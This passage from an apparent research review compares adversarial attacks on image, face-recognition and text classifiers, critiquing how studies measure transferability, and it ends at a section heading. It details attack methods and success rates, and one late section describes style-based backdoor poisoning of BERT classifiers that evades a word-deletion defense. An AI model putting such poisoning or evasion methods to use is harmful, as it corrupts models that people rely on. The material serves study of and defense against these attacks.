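Batch normalization, used in ResNet-50 and many other networks, standardizes each channel during training using its mean and spread over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reported that the technique makes networks less robust. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) confirmed this in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* and also tested transfer. Removing batch normalization lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.5% to 71.6% but raised its accuracy under a weak iterative attack from 19.5% to 28.0%.

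ResNet-50 also became a much better surrogate without batch normalization. Its I-FGSM images fooled five other networks 88.7% of the time on average, up from 69.1% with batch normalization. Against Inception v3, the rate rose from 34.2% to 72.1%. That is a larger gain than StyLess brought to I-FGSM on the same pair of networks, although the settings differed, and removing batch normalization requires no extra gradients during the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the average over the other five networks rose from 41.6% to 57.8%.

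Benz and colleagues explain this using the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues: batch normalization makes a network rely more on non-robust features, which transfer less well than robust ones. They tested this with images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. Early in training, about 80% of the answers that a network with batch normalization gave on test images matched the robust features, but later its answers mostly matched the non-robust ones. A network without batch normalization never used the non-robust features. When only non-robust features were useful, as in the random relabeling experiment, it learned nothing, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing. So whether a network uses the useful non-robust features in its data depends on its design.

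The order in which networks learn features suggests that stopping a surrogate's training early could also improve it. When Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 at successive stages of training, transfer improved sharply at first and then slowly declined.

Fragility depends on both what each channel detects and how the network weights it. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) adversarially trained only the batch normalization layers of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. These layers learn a scale and shift for each channel. The networks became moderately robust although their filters had not changed. StyLess also rescales channels, but at random. Some of its random scalings may weaken the surrogate's most fragile channels, but the method does not select for them.

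### Selecting features by importance

An attacker can also look for shared features directly, without deciding whether they are style or content. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, do this with a method called FIA. They make many copies of the clean photograph, delete random pixels from each, and compute how strongly every activation in a middle layer of the surrogate supports the correct label. Averaging over the copies gives each activation a weight, Δ. The attack then changes the image to minimize

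$$\sum \Delta \odot f_k(x^{*})$$

where f_k(x*) are the activations of layer k for the adversarial image and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This lowers activations that support the correct label and raises those that oppose it.

The averaging is meant to remove features specific to the surrogate. Suppose one activation has gradients of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2 on three copies, and another has 3.0, −2.9 and 0.2. The second activation looks more important on the first copy alone, but the averages are 2.0 and 0.1, so FIA concentrates on the first activation.

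With Inception v3 as the surrogate, FIA fooled six other networks 74.0% of the time on average, compared with 36.7% for MI-FGSM. An attack that distorts the features of a middle layer indiscriminately reached 43.9%. Selecting features therefore seems to matter more than working in a middle layer. But part of the 30-point difference may arise because FIA uses the correct label and the indiscriminate attack does not. FIA's averaging takes little compute. Luo, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, ran FIA with 30 copies and ten steps, or 40 gradients, while StyLess computes 550 and STM 200.

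FIA is not designed to avoid texture. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose random pixel deletion because it preserves an image's general texture and spatial structure. FIA can therefore give a texture feature a high weight if the surrogate uses it consistently.

Luo, Ge and Wang's method, SAFER, keeps FIA's procedure but alters the copies in two other ways. The first step, BlockMix, divides the photograph into a grid of 25 blocks and gives each block a 10% chance of being replaced by one from an image of another category. The second, Self-Mix, converts the result into its frequency components, rotates a copy of that spectrum by up to 45 degrees, adds it back at 40% strength and converts the sum into an image. BlockMix mainly disturbs the recognizable content, which they call semantic features, while Self-Mix mainly disturbs "abstract" features such as texture and edges.

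The table shows how each step affects average success rates against four ordinary and three ensemble-adversarially trained networks, with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

| Version | Ordinary targets (%) | Hardened targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step (MI-FGSM) | 37.9 | 12.6 |
| BlockMix only | 64.6 | 27.2 |
| Self-Mix only | 74.9 | 42.1 |
| Both | 81.8 | 45.3 |

Luo and colleagues say that SAFER works because it disrupts semantic and abstract features together, but the way it computes the weights suggests nearly the reverse. In FIA, a feature that responds inconsistently across the altered copies should average out and receive a low weight. Self-Mix changes texture, so features that depend on the exact texture should lose weight, and the attack should then concentrate on the rest. If so, the strong result for Self-Mix favors the style account. But SAFER's two steps are not equally strong,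 since BlockMix leaves 90% of blocks unchanged while Self-Mix changes the whole spectrum. High frequencies also contain edges, which carry shape. And in the same study, FIA, which only deletes pixels, reached 76.8% on ordinary targets and 36.8% on hardened ones, so altering texture seems to add something only on hardened networks.

SAFER also did better than FIA against five vision transformers, with an average success rate of 51.0% compared with 42.2% for FIA and 16.9% for MI-FGSM. SAFER and FIA therefore find features that carry over to quite different designs, although neither method determines whether those features are stylistic.

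### Flat regions of the loss

Another explanation needs no types of feature at all. Suppose that the target's loss near the adversarial image x* looks like the surrogate's loss shifted by a small amount s. If x* is at a peak of the surrogate's loss J_S, where the slope is zero, the target's loss J_T is roughly

$$J_T(x^{*}) \approx J_S(x^{*}+s) \approx J_S(x^{*}) - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\|s\|^2$$

where c measures how sharply the peak curves. Imagine a sharp peak with a loss of 10 and a curvature of 8, and a flatter one with a loss of 7 and a curvature of 1. The sharp peak is better on the surrogate. But with a shift of 1.5, the target's loss is 10 − 9 = 1 at the sharp peak and about 7 − 1.1 = 5.9 at the flat one. Real attacks usually end at the limit of the budget, where the slope need not be zero, but a loss that changes slowly in every direction still makes transfer more likely.

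*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* bases an attack on this idea. Before each step, the attacker finds the small change to the image that most weakens the attack, then updates the image to strengthen the attack at that point. StyLess and STM can be read as less direct versions of the same idea, because an image that keeps the loss high across many altered surrogates or restyled copies must lie where the loss is insensitive to those alterations. Adding noise to the surrogate's early feature maps may help for the same reason, and *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) reports that this requires no extra computation.

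A related explanation is that a steady gradient, one that changes little between nearby images, might improve transfer by itself, for the same reason that momentum does. The results of Benz and colleagues fit this explanation. They compared the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy, and treated agreement between the two as a sign of robust features. The gradients agreed less in networks with batch normalization and stayed almost identical in networks with adversarial training. Because the loss can have a steady gradient where it is steep as well as where it is flat, an experiment would have to measure both steadiness and flatness.

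### Networks that rely less on style

The accounts disagree about networks that ignore style. Instance normalization provides some early evidence, because a network trained with it discards each image's own channel means and spreads. If style features are the fragile ones, such a network should be harder to attack. Benz and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 with instance normalization kept only 13.7% accuracy under the weak attack, compared with 19.5% with batch normalization and 28.0% with neither. It was also less accurate on clean photographs, at 68.0%, but its accuracy under attack was the lowest of the three even as a share of clean accuracy. (On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with instance normalization did slightly better than one with batch normalization.)

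Benz and colleagues infer that style is probably robust, since changing a color, for example, usually takes a large change in pixel values. Liang and Xiao cite their work on batch normalization but assume that style is not robust. Each view may be right about some style features, because the small pixel changes allowed in an attack can easily alter the faint grain of a dog's fur but not its overall color. The experiment used attacks computed on the network being attacked, so it doesn't show how well attacks transfer to or from that network.

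Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs, and it relies mostly on shape. A direct test could compute the same attack on this network and on an ordinary ResNet-50, then try the resulting images on two networks of another design, one trained on ordinary photographs and one on repainted ones. The table shows which surrogate should do better under each account.

| Target's training images | If style hinders transfer | If shared features drive transfer | If flatness drives transfer |
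|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Repainted surrogate | Ordinary surrogate | Whichever has the flatter loss |
| Repainted photographs | Repainted surrogate | Repainted surrogate | Whichever has the flatter loss |

The ordinary target is the informative one because the style account and the shared-feature account imply different results for it. The experimenter would also have to measure each surrogate's robustness, since training on repainted images could change robustness too, and Springer and colleagues showed that even a little robustness matters a lot for transfer. Liang and Xiao's experiments include no network trained to ignore style.

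CLIP allows a comparison in which the main network stays the same. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and it classifies a photograph by finding the class description whose features are closest to the image's. *CLAP* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds a small network after these encoders to remove style. It trains this network to give the same output for paired descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a sketch of a dog", and different outputs for different classes. It uses text because the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues requires every style factor to change, and replacing "photo" with "sketch" in a sentence is easier than redrawing the photograph. After training, the same small network processes the image features. Its style factors include color, art style and the size of the object, so they only partly match the AdaIN definition.

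If attacks from other networks act mainly on style, CLIP with this addition should resist them better than CLIP alone, because the added network would discard part of the damage. If style hinders transfer, attacks computed on the combined model should also transfer better than attacks computed on CLIP alone. Cai and colleagues report that the addition improves robustness to various perturbations, but this doesn't settle either prediction. Testing the first would require attacking the combined model with attacks computed on other networks, and testing the second would require computing attacks on the combined model and trying them on other networks.

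## The opposite approach: hiding the attack in the style

An unrestricted attack has no pixel budget. The altered picture only has to look natural and still show the same object, so an attacker can freely change a dog's overall color, which could barely change under a pixel budget of 16. Several groups have built such attacks by separating style from content. They try to keep the content and search for a style that makes the classifier fail, which is the reverse of what Liang and Xiao recommend.

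### Searching for a harmful style

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, let the attacker adjust the same channel statistics that AdaIN replaces. They pass a photograph through the early and middle layers of VGG-19 and change the mean and spread of each channel. If F is an activation and μ is its channel's mean, the new activation is

$$F' = e^{a}(F - \mu) + e^{b}\mu, \qquad |a| \leq \epsilon,\ |b| \leq \epsilon$$

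The first factor multiplies the spread and the second multiplies the mean. ε is ln 1.5 for untargeted attacks, so each statistic can at most grow by half or shrink to two thirds of its original value. It is ln 2 for targeted attacks, so each statistic can at most double or halve.

Suppose the attacker takes the earlier channel, with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, raises its mean by half and shrinks its spread to two thirds. The values become 4, 5.33, 6.67 and 8. They are still evenly spaced and rising, so the content is the same by the AdaIN definition. StyLess also changes these statistics, but it draws them at random inside the surrogate. Here the attacker optimizes them, and the target receives the result. The layer used for ImageNet has 512 channels, each with a mean and a spread, so the attacker searches over 1,024 numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values.

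The attack also needs a decoder, because a classifier takes images as input rather than feature maps. Xu and colleagues trained one on pairs of images from the same class. They combined the content of the first image with the statistics of the second and trained the decoder to produce the corresponding image. This assumes that two images of the same class differ only in style. The assumption is loose, since two photographs of spaniels can also differ in pose and background.

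The attacker feeds the decoded picture to the classifier, computes how the classifier's loss depends on the 1,024 numbers, and adjusts them, with a penalty if the picture's own feature maps stray from the intended ones. In a second version, the attacker supplies several style images and searches among mixtures of their statistics. Both versions are white-box attacks because they use the target network's gradients.

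Attacks hidden in the style work very well against networks hardened with pixel-based adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of four such networks in percent. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an iterative attack with a pixel budget, similar to I-FGSM but usually started from a random point. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Hardened network | Original images | PGD | Decoded without a style change | Feature-space attack |
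|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaption (SVHN) | 84.84 | 52.84 | 84.81 | 2.56 |
| Madry (CIFAR-10) | 77.84 | 41.43 | 77.35 | 7.05 |
| TRADES (CIFAR-10) | 84.97 | 54.02 | 84.01 | 8.64 |
| Denoise (ImageNet) | 61.25 | 12.50 | 64.00 | 1.25 |

The fourth column is a control in which images pass through the decoder without a change in style. This hardly affects accuracy, so the errors come from the optimized changes and not from poor reconstruction.

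*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, includes an experiment with CIFAR-10 networks trained on each kind of attack. Training on PGD images cut PGD's success rate from 99.6% to 44.2%, but the style attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time. Training on the style attack cut its success rate from 100% to 73.3%, while PGD still succeeded 92.7% of the time. The two attacks therefore seem to exploit largely different weaknesses.

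### Whether the content stays fixed

Xu and colleagues showed 110 people pairs of images for three seconds each and asked which one was realistic. People chose the attacked image over the original 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart. But this average covers a range of attack strengths, including images that had only passed through the decoder. When each statistic could change by a factor of up to 1.1, the attack was nearly invisible. People chose the attacked image 48.6% of the time, and ResNet-50's accuracy was 51.6%. At a factor of 1.5, the usual strength for untargeted attacks, the accuracy was 4.7%, but the attack was fairly noticeable, and people chose the attacked image only 35.8% of the time.

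The question was also about realism, and a picture can look realistic while showing a slightly different object. The attack seems to change more than style. In the appendix to the earlier version, Xu and colleagues changed the means and the spreads separately. The means mostly affected the background and overall color tone, while the spreads tended to affect relative color and the object's shape, which is content in the everyday sense.

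Xu and colleagues' distance measurements also suggest that the style attack changes content. They removed each channel's mean and spread from the feature maps of the original and attacked images, then measured the distance between what remained, which is the content as AdaIN defines it. For the Madry network, the distance was 25.1 after decoding alone, 43.4 after the style attack and 41.7 after PGD. They treat the similarity to PGD as evidence that the style attack makes only modest changes to the features. But if the attack changed only style, the distance should have stayed near 25. The attacker leaves the content of the feature maps unchanged, but the decoder may be unable to produce an image with exactly those maps, so some of the change ends up in the content.

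The large pixel changes are also weaker evidence of restyling than they seem, because the largest change mostly reflects how imperfectly the decoder redraws the photograph. In the examples that Xu and colleagues print, the largest change to a pixel is between 121 and 192 out of 255. But on the hardened ImageNet network, the decoder alone produced a largest change of 0.88 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 for the untargeted attack.

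### From one network to another

Xu and colleagues report no tests on unseen networks, so their results don't contradict Liang and Xiao's claim about transfer. A simpler attack, from Zhou, Pei and Zhan's *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (2022), comes closer to contradicting it. The attack replaces the style of a CIFAR-10 image with that of an image from another class. The style image is one that two auxiliary networks, one trained on robust features and one on non-robust features, both confidently assign to the desired class. The attack computes no gradients on the target network. The paper gives the example of a forest image that a network labelled "deer" although there was no deer in it.

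The restyled images fooled four convolutional networks between 90% and 99.7% of the time, and it made little difference which of the four designs the attacker had used to choose the style. If style features were generally specific to one network, the attack should not have transferred this well. But the evidence is weak. The preprint still has a placeholder for the fourth author's name, and its only evidence that people still recognize the objects is example pictures. Those pictures are 32 pixels wide, which leaves little detail to recognize once the background has changed.

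### STAR: a flat region for a restyled image

Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *STAR*, a paper for the 2026 Financial Cryptography conference, argue that earlier style attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to the surrogate. Their remedy is to restyle the photograph while looking for a flat region of the loss, where a small change to the image does not undo the attack. They minimize

$$100\,L_{content} + 1000\,L_{style} + 5\,L_{edge} + 5\,L_{smooth} + 1000\,L_{adv}$$

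The first term keeps the picture's VGG-19 activations close to the photograph's, and the second moves its Gram matrices toward those of a painting. The next two preserve outlines and suppress speckle. The last term is the attack. Before each update, an inner loop of 40 steps looks for a nearby image on which the attack does worst, and the attacker computes the update there. (As printed, the update rules use the true label and would make the image easier to classify. They describe an attack only if the label is a wrong one that the attacker wants.)

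With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Luo and colleagues report a 95% black-box success rate on ImageNet, 24 percentage points higher than earlier style attacks. The table gives the percentage success rates of STAR and two of the attacks they compared it with. AdvST also restyles the image after an artwork, while DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Target | AdvST | DiffAttack | STAR |
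|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Inception v3 | 46 | 69 | 84 |
| VGG-19 | 65 | 75 | 97 |
| DenseNet-201 | 48 | 50 | 91 |
| AlexNet | 89 | 52 | 100 |
| MobileNet v2 | 82 | 77 | 99 |
| Average without the surrogate | 66.0 | 64.6 | 94.2 |

The 95% average covers all six networks, including the surrogate. Over the unseen networks alone, the average is 94.2%, and STAR's lead over AdvST is 28 points instead of 24. With the other four surrogates, that average ranges from 88.6% to 94.2%. The claim roughly holds for these targets, but all of them are convolutional networks, and VGG-19 is not fully unseen because STAR uses a VGG-19 to compute its content and style terms. Luo and colleagues tested a vision transformer only on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Attacks from ResNet-56, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 fooled it 76% to 83% of the time, compared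 with 87% to 100% for the other unseen networks.

A bigger problem is that restyling alone can cause a classifier to make mistakes, as it did with the repainted photographs of Geirhos and colleagues. STAR's restyling may be much milder, but readers need to know how often it fools the target models without an attack.

*STAR* reports in its abstract that removing the search for flat regions reduces transferability by 28%. The text bases this on a drop in success from 99% to 71%, but the table gives 85% for the same version, a drop of only 14 points. The starting value of 99% also matches the white-box rate, and Luo and colleagues don't say that they ran this experiment on unseen networks, so it may not measure transferability.

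If the ablation removed L_adv, as the paper describes, even the correct success rate would not measure the effect of flatness, because L_adv is the entire attack term. Only ordinary style transfer would remain, and a success rate of 71% or 85% would mean that restyling alone causes most of the errors. If the ablation removed only the inner loop, as the abstract implies, the result would give some evidence about flatness but none about restyling. If 85% is the correct value, the removed part matters less than the style term or the edge term, whose removal lowered success to 72% and 73%. The 28% loss is therefore unverified, and the contribution of flatness to STAR is unknown.

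### DifAttack and another meaning of "disentangled"

*DifAttack* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, AAAI 2024) also separates an image into two parts and changes only one of them. The parts are an adversarial feature, which is whatever makes classifiers err, and a visual feature, which is whatever determines how the picture looks. This split is unrelated to the one between style and content.

They learn the split by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from it. Two sets of filters extract the visual and adversarial features from the code, and a third set recombines them. The training data are clean photographs, each paired with a PGD version computed on surrogates. The autoencoder swaps the adversarial features within each pair. The image that combines the clean photograph's visual feature with the PGD image's adversarial feature should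 look like the clean photograph but fool every surrogate. The opposite combination should look like the PGD image but fool none of them.

A photograph and its PGD version look almost the same, so we learn little from the swap about what makes up a picture's appearance. Color, texture and shape can all stay in the visual feature, while the adversarial feature can hold faint texture, faint edges or anything else that PGD changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues define style by what an alteration may change, and the alteration here is the PGD attack.

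DifAttack's success rates don't measure transferability, because the attacker keeps correcting the image using the target's class scores. The attacker holds the visual feature fixed, makes a small batch of random variations of the adversarial one, and queries the target with each. The search then moves toward the variations that did best, for up to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, with a pixel budget of 12, untargeted attacks succeeded on every test image against four networks, after an average of 90 to 165 queries. Targeted attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time but needed 1,901 to 3,201 queries. Against Imagga, a commercial image-tagging service, DifAttack reached 90% for untargeted attacks and 70% for targeted ones within 500 queries.

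To test whether the split mattered, Liu and colleagues divided the code into two random halves instead. Against ResNet-18, untargeted success fell from 100% to 84%, and the average number of queries rose from 156 to 2,324. But the reconstruction error also rose, from 10 to 57. A less faithful autoencoder uses up much of the pixel budget on reconstruction errors, so the extra filters may have helped as much by improving the pictures as by separating the features.

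### Aging a face to fool a recognition system

The most detailed measurements of transfer for style attacks concern faces. A face-recognition system decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their features, and accepts the match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, introduced an attack called BoundStyle and a defense called StyleAT. BoundStyle uses StyleGAN3, a network that generates face images from a list of numbers called a latent code. The attacker first finds the code l that reproduces a photograph, then looks for the change δ that makes the new face least similar to another photograph of the same person:

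$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \beta}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(F(G(l+\delta)),\ F(x_e)\big)$$

G is the generator, F is the recognition network and x_e is the photograph on file. The bound β limits the length of the change to the code, but there is no separate limit on the change to the pixels. "Style" is a loose term here. When Shapira and colleagues examined the main directions of change, they found aging, lighting, head pose and face width. Most of the methods discussed so far would treat pose and face width as content.

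They tested seven recognition models, six of them convolutional and one a transformer, and attacked each model with images computed on each of the others. Their transferability score for surrogate i is

$$T_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}}$$

where ASR_ij is the success rate on model j of attacks computed on model i, and N is 7. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time on its own surrogate and 45% on average elsewhere, its score is 0.75. The overall score T averages this over all seven surrogates.

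BoundStyle scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, two collections of face photographs. DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that edits faces with a diffusion model, scored 0.43 and 0.68. DiffPrivate's images transferred especially badly from convolutional networks to the transformer, which still recognized 90% to 97% of the people in LFW. The transformer recognized only 49% when the attacker had access to it.

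Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise along with its visible edits. DiffPrivate's changes contained more fine detail than BoundStyle's, and filters that remove noise, such as JPEG compression, weakened DiffPrivate considerably but barely affected BoundStyle. This suggests that large, visible changes transfer between models better than faint patterns do.

However, DiffPrivate's stopping rule weakens the comparison. The method normally stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, and an image that barely fools one model is unlikely to fool another. When Shapira and colleagues turned this rule off, DiffPrivate scored between 0.53 and 0.61 on LFW, depending on the number of steps. They warn against comparing these values with the main results, but the rule probably explains part of the gap.

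The more serious problem is that strong edits may change who the person appears to be. The transferability scores come from the largest edits, with β = 3. In a study with 181 participants, people correctly matched about 85% of the unedited pairs that showed the same person, but only 33.2% when one of the faces had been edited this strongly. The recognition models matched between 39.5% and 52.6% of such pairs in LFW, even when the attacker had full access to the models. If most people no longer see the same person, a model that rejects the match has hardly made a mistake, and different models will tend to agree. With β = 1, people still matched 64.8% of the pairs, while the models matched at least 90% in LFW. A transferability score for edits of that size would be better evidence of shared weaknesses, but Shapira and colleagues don't report one.

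#### Training against these edits

StyleAT further trains an existing recognition model on a mixture of clean faces, faces edited with BoundStyle, and edited faces with added pixel perturbations. A full attack takes 30 steps, but StyleAT uses only three, which keeps training to about four days on eight graphics processors.

| ResNet on LFW, accuracy (%) | No defense | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean faces | 99.1 | 99.5 |
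| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 70.8 | 84.3 |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 39.5 | 50.7 |
| DiffPrivate, strongest setting | 33.8 | 47.2 |

These attackers had full access to the defended model. The defense helped even against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training. It helped more when the attacker knew only the undefended version and had to transfer the attack. In that setting, the defense raised the accuracy of another convolutional network, RepVGG, on LFW against the strongest DiffPrivate edits from 38.0% to 88.9%. An attack that transfers between undefended models therefore may not transfer to a model trained to tolerate such edits.

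As in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, defending against pixel perturbations did little to stop style attacks. Adding pixel perturbations to StyleAT's training changed accuracy against BoundStyle by only about one point, up or down. It raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, which fits the finding that DiffPrivate relies partly on pixel noise.

### Whether the pixel budget resolves the conflict with StyLess

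Liang and Xiao advise attackers to avoid style features, but these attacks rely on style and some of them transfer well. The simplest explanation is that the attackers work under different limits.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Limit on the change | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyLess | Pixels | 16 per pixel | None |
| Feature-space attack | Channel means and spreads | A factor of 1.5 or 2 | Full |
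| STAR | The style of the whole image | Appearance terms in the loss, and possibly 16 per pixel | None |
| DifAttack | The adversarial part of a code | 12 per pixel | Scores from up to 10,000 queries |
| BoundStyle | The latent code of a face | Length of the change to the code | None in the transfer tests |

Success rates from different rows can't be ranked against each other, because an attacker who may change the whole picture has more ways to cause an error than one who may only add faint noise. The attacks are also checked differently. Subtracting one image from the other shows whether a budgeted attack stayed within its limit, but an unrestricted attack needs someone to judge whether the picture still looks natural and shows the same thing, and its success rate means little without that judgment.

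The difference in limits also suggests how both approaches could be right. The faint style features that a budget of 16 can reverse may be specific to one network, while most networks probably use bolder ones, such as a dog's overall color. Avoiding style would then help an attack with a small budget but hurt one with no limit on its changes.

But this explanation supports only a narrower claim than Liang and Xiao's, which is that style features in general are specific to the surrogate. The repainted photographs of Geirhos and colleagues and the restyled images of Zhou and colleagues suggest that large changes of style mislead many networks at once. The claim could still hold for faint style features, but none of these experiments isolates them. The closest evidence is DiffPrivate's weaker transfer, but its pixel noise may not be stylistic. Work by Ilyas and colleagues also gives some reason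 to expect that networks share faint features.

Luo and colleagues call STAR unrestricted, but their list of settings includes a pixel limit that keeps the overall perturbation within 16/255. Elsewhere they say they apply this limit only when they report results with a budget, and their pseudocode has no such step. If the limit did apply, STAR would be a style attack that transfers well under the same budget as StyLess, which might seem to contradict the explanation. Even then, it wouldn't show that style is the better place for an attack. From ResNet-50, STAR fooled Inception v3 on 84% of images, which is less than Liang and Xiao report for the ordinary MTDI attack, even without StyLess. This comparison is rough because the images and trained networks differ.

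A direct test would compare an attack on content with an attack on style at budgets from 4 to 64, keeping everything else the same. Both attacks would be computed on one surrogate and tried on the same unseen networks. The attack on content would be penalized for changing the channel statistics, and the attack on style for changing the normalized feature maps. Both would change pixels directly, since the decoder of Xu and colleagues introduces errors far larger than 16. If the budget explains the conflict, the attack on content should transfer better at small budgets and the attack on style at large ones. If the attack on style transfers equally well even at a budget of 4, then faint style features are not specific to the surrogate, and the main assumption behind StyLess is wrong.

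## Style and content in text, speech and video

The image methods rely on pixels and activations being numbers, which an attacker can change by any small amount. Sound and video also consist of numbers, but text consists of words. "Style" also means something different in each medium, because each has its own ways of presenting the same content.

| Medium | What counts as style | What counts as content | How researchers separate them |
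|---|---|---|---|
| Images | The mean and spread of each feature channel | The pattern that remains without them | A calculation inside a network |
| Text | Word choice and sentence structure | The meaning | Rewriting the text with a language model |
| Speech | Pitch, rhythm and loudness | The words, and for some systems the speaker's identity | Generating the recording again with new pitch and rhythm |
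| Video | Color and texture | The objects and their movement | Gram matrices, with a penalty for flicker |

Most attacks on text, speech and video models disguise their perturbations as changes in style. They tend to find adversarial examples by querying the target model, so their success rates usually don't measure transfer.

### Why AdaIN doesn't work on words

A text classifier first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. Its later layers therefore have channels and positions, like those of an image network, with one position for each word or piece. Someone could replace a channel's mean and spread over one sentence with those from another sentence, but the result would be difficult to turn back into text.

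Suppose one number in the embedding measures praise and is 1 for "fine" and 3 for "superb". A small step might raise the value for "fine" to 1.4, but no word has that value. Rounding to the nearest word gives "fine" again, and a step large enough to reach "superb" changes the meaning. An image attacker can add up ten steps of 1.6 because every step produces a valid picture.

Channel statistics also hold much of a sentence's meaning. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 0, 0 and 3 across the words of "The film is superb", and 0, 0, 0 and 1 across "The film is fine". Removing the mean and spread gives −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73 for both sentences, which erases the difference between strong and mild praise. That difference is content. In a photograph, the positions of high activations reveal an object's shape, but in a film review it matters more that a word of praise occurs than where it occurs.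 A sentence also has few positions to average over. Film reviews in a common test set have about 19 words each, while the layer that StyLess alters in ResNet-50 has 3,136 positions.

An attacker could avoid the problem of producing text by altering the statistics only inside a surrogate model and using its gradients to choose replacement words. But altering the statistics would still change the meaning as well as the style, so the attack would not be "style-less" in the intended sense.

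### Rewriting a sentence in another style

In *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi, Chen and colleagues attacked classifiers by paraphrasing text. They define style as patterns of word choice and sentence structure that are independent of meaning. To change it, they used a system called STRAP. One language model rewrites a sentence in plain wording, which should remove its style, and a second model rewrites the plain version in the desired style. Content is then whatever the paraphrase leaves unchanged, much as in the definition by von Kügelgen and colleagues.

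The attacker rewrites a sentence in five styles (Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets) and sends each version to the classifier. The attack succeeds if any version changes the label. If several do, the attacker keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, the attacker generates new paraphrases and tries again, using at most 50 queries per sentence.

Qi and colleagues tested three language models on film reviews, hate speech and news topics. The table compares their attack's success rates with those of SCPN, an older attack that paraphrases a sentence to change its structure.

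| Task | Attack | BERT (%) | ALBERT (%) | DistilBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Style | 91.5 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| | Sentence structure | 52.8 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| Hate speech | Style | 51.3 | 59.0 | 31.0 |
| | Sentence structure | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| News topic | Style | 58.4 | 80.7 | 89.5 |
| | Sentence structure | 33.0 | 30.9 | 51.0 |

Both attacks did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues suspect that a few abusive words largely determine the label there and that paraphrasing rarely replaces them.

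These are success rates against the model the attacker queried, so they don't measure transfer. The three models are also closely related, so even if BERT's adversarial examples also fooled DistilBERT, we would learn little about transfer to a different architecture.

#### Paraphrases that change the answer

Many of the successes were not real mistakes by the classifier, because the review's sentiment had changed. Qi and colleagues asked three people whether 200 adversarial film reviews still expressed the original sentiment. By majority vote, only 49.5% did, slightly more than the 43% for SCPN. If the 49.5% figure holds for all three models, the attack produced a genuine adversarial example for fewer than half of the reviews.

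Even a good paraphraser can produce a low share of valid examples, because the search favors paraphrases that change the sentiment. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 paraphrases accidentally reverse the sentiment and that the classifier labels 95% of all sentences correctly. It will correctly give a new label to about 48 of the 50 reversed sentences and incorrectly give one to about 48 of the other 950. Half of the apparent successes are then invalid, although 95% of the paraphrases kept the sentiment.

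This would also distort a transfer test. Every accurate classifier should give the new label to a review whose sentiment has been reversed, so the invalid examples would appear to transfer best. A useful test would have to remove them first.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from style. In one example from Qi and colleagues, a reviewer calls a film "an eye-opener". Of the five versions, only the tweet version fooled the classifier. But the other four call the film a "great" eye-opener, while the tweet version leaves out "great" and contains the phrase "no idea". The classifier may have reacted to these word choices, which are no more typical of tweets than of other writing.

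#### Style as a hidden trigger

Qi and colleagues also used style in a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training data. They rewrote some training sentences in a chosen style and gave them all the same label. The trained model then gave that label to most sentences in that style. On film reviews, biblical style worked best, succeeding 94.7% of the time against BERT, compared with 72.3% for tweet style. BERT also distinguished biblical paraphrases from original sentences more accurately (94.7%) than tweet paraphrases (78.4%).

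A defense that deletes suspicious words lowered the success of the style backdoor by only 0.8 points on average. It lowered the success of two backdoors that use inserted words or sentences by 66.9 and 45.5 points. Style is harder to remove because it extends over the whole sentence. More recent work, such as *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) and *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), still uses style as a trigger.

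Backdoors show that language models can easily learn to recognize style, but they do not show that ordinary models share the same weaknesses, because the attacker creates the weakness during training. Changed meanings are also a problem for backdoor attacks, as *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change a sentence's true label.

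### Fake news in the style of a reliable source

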